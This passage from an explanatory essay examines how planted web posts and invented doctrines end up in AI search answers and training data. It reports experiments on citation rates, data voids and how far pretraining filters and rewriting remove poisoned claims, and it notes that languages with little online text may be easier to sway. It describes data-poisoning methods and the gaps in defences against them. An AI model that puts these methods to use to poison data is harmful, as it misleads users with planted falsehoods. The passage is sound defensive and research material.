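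Corrections do not always help so quickly. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Some repeated the misinformation even after Full Fact had published articles about it. AI answers can mislead professional researchers too. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes how Google's AI answers and a real company's fictional website made the reporter fear having missed something major in an investigation for ProPublica.

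*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often this happens, using ten invented topics, including products, places and an abstract concept. The researchers published a few posts about each topic with distinctive made-up details. Over the next seven days, they asked ten AI search services three questions per topic each day, collecting 2,100 answers. The services cited one of the planted posts in 32.4 percent of the answers and repeated a made-up detail in 28.8 percent.

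Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one answer, all within two days. The services seem to have misread the name of the tenth. Results differed greatly between services. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the posts for the most topics, while DeepSeek cited none. It is unclear whether DeepSeek rejected the posts or didn't find them. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four tools that search the English-language web cited the abstract concept but mostly did not cite the other topics. The overall average therefore probably overstates the risk for English-speaking users.

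The abstract concept is the closest of the ten to an invented doctrine. Six services picked it up, and 34.8 percent of answers about it repeated a made-up detail. But repeating a detail does not amount to endorsing it, and no other page discussed the subjects of the questions. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) studies such gaps in coverage, known as data voids, using 56 invented claims, including one that governments use 5G towers to move people to rural areas.

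A private esoteric system is a data void too. If its inventor publishes the only page about Quessaphel, a chatbot that searches for the name will find that page and nothing to contradict it, whereas a search for Saturn and lead will also return histories of alchemy and chemistry. So if the inventor asks about Quessaphel a week later and gets a fluent summary, it is probably a paraphrase of their own website. Asking again in a new chat, with search, memory and custom instructions switched off, would show whether the model itself has learned the name.

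### What the defences catch

Developers filter web text before pretraining, mainly to remove spam and poor writing. In the comment experiment, rule-based filters for features such as length and repetition kept 28.8 percent of the pages. A language filter kept 40.4 percent of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1 percent of what remained. Together, the filters removed about 94 percent of the pages, but they didn't specifically detect the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2 percent compared with 5.5 percent.

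Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference because Graf and colleagues applied it to whole documents, and two articles with the same comment underneath are still different documents. None of these steps checks whether a claim is true, so they could keep a well-written treatise on planetary metals and might remove a badly formatted chemistry page.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning. A good paraphrase is meant to preserve what a text asserts, so a plainly stated doctrine should survive rewriting better than a string of magical words.

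Graf and colleagues propose further defences. Developers could separate comments from the main text of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare a page with earlier copies to spot new additions. Website owners could require people to log in and limit how often they post. These measures seem sensible, but the researchers did not test them.

The companies also process user chats before training. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that the company removes the link to the user's account and filters or obscures sensitive data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes steps to reduce personal information. These steps protect privacy but wouldn't necessarily remove a false doctrine.

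Models may be easier to influence in languages with little text online, because a campaign can write less and still supply a large share of that text. Religious sites already supply much of the text in many of these languages. A few committed writers could plausibly change how a model describes their tradition in one of them more than thousands could in English, though nobody appears to have measured this.
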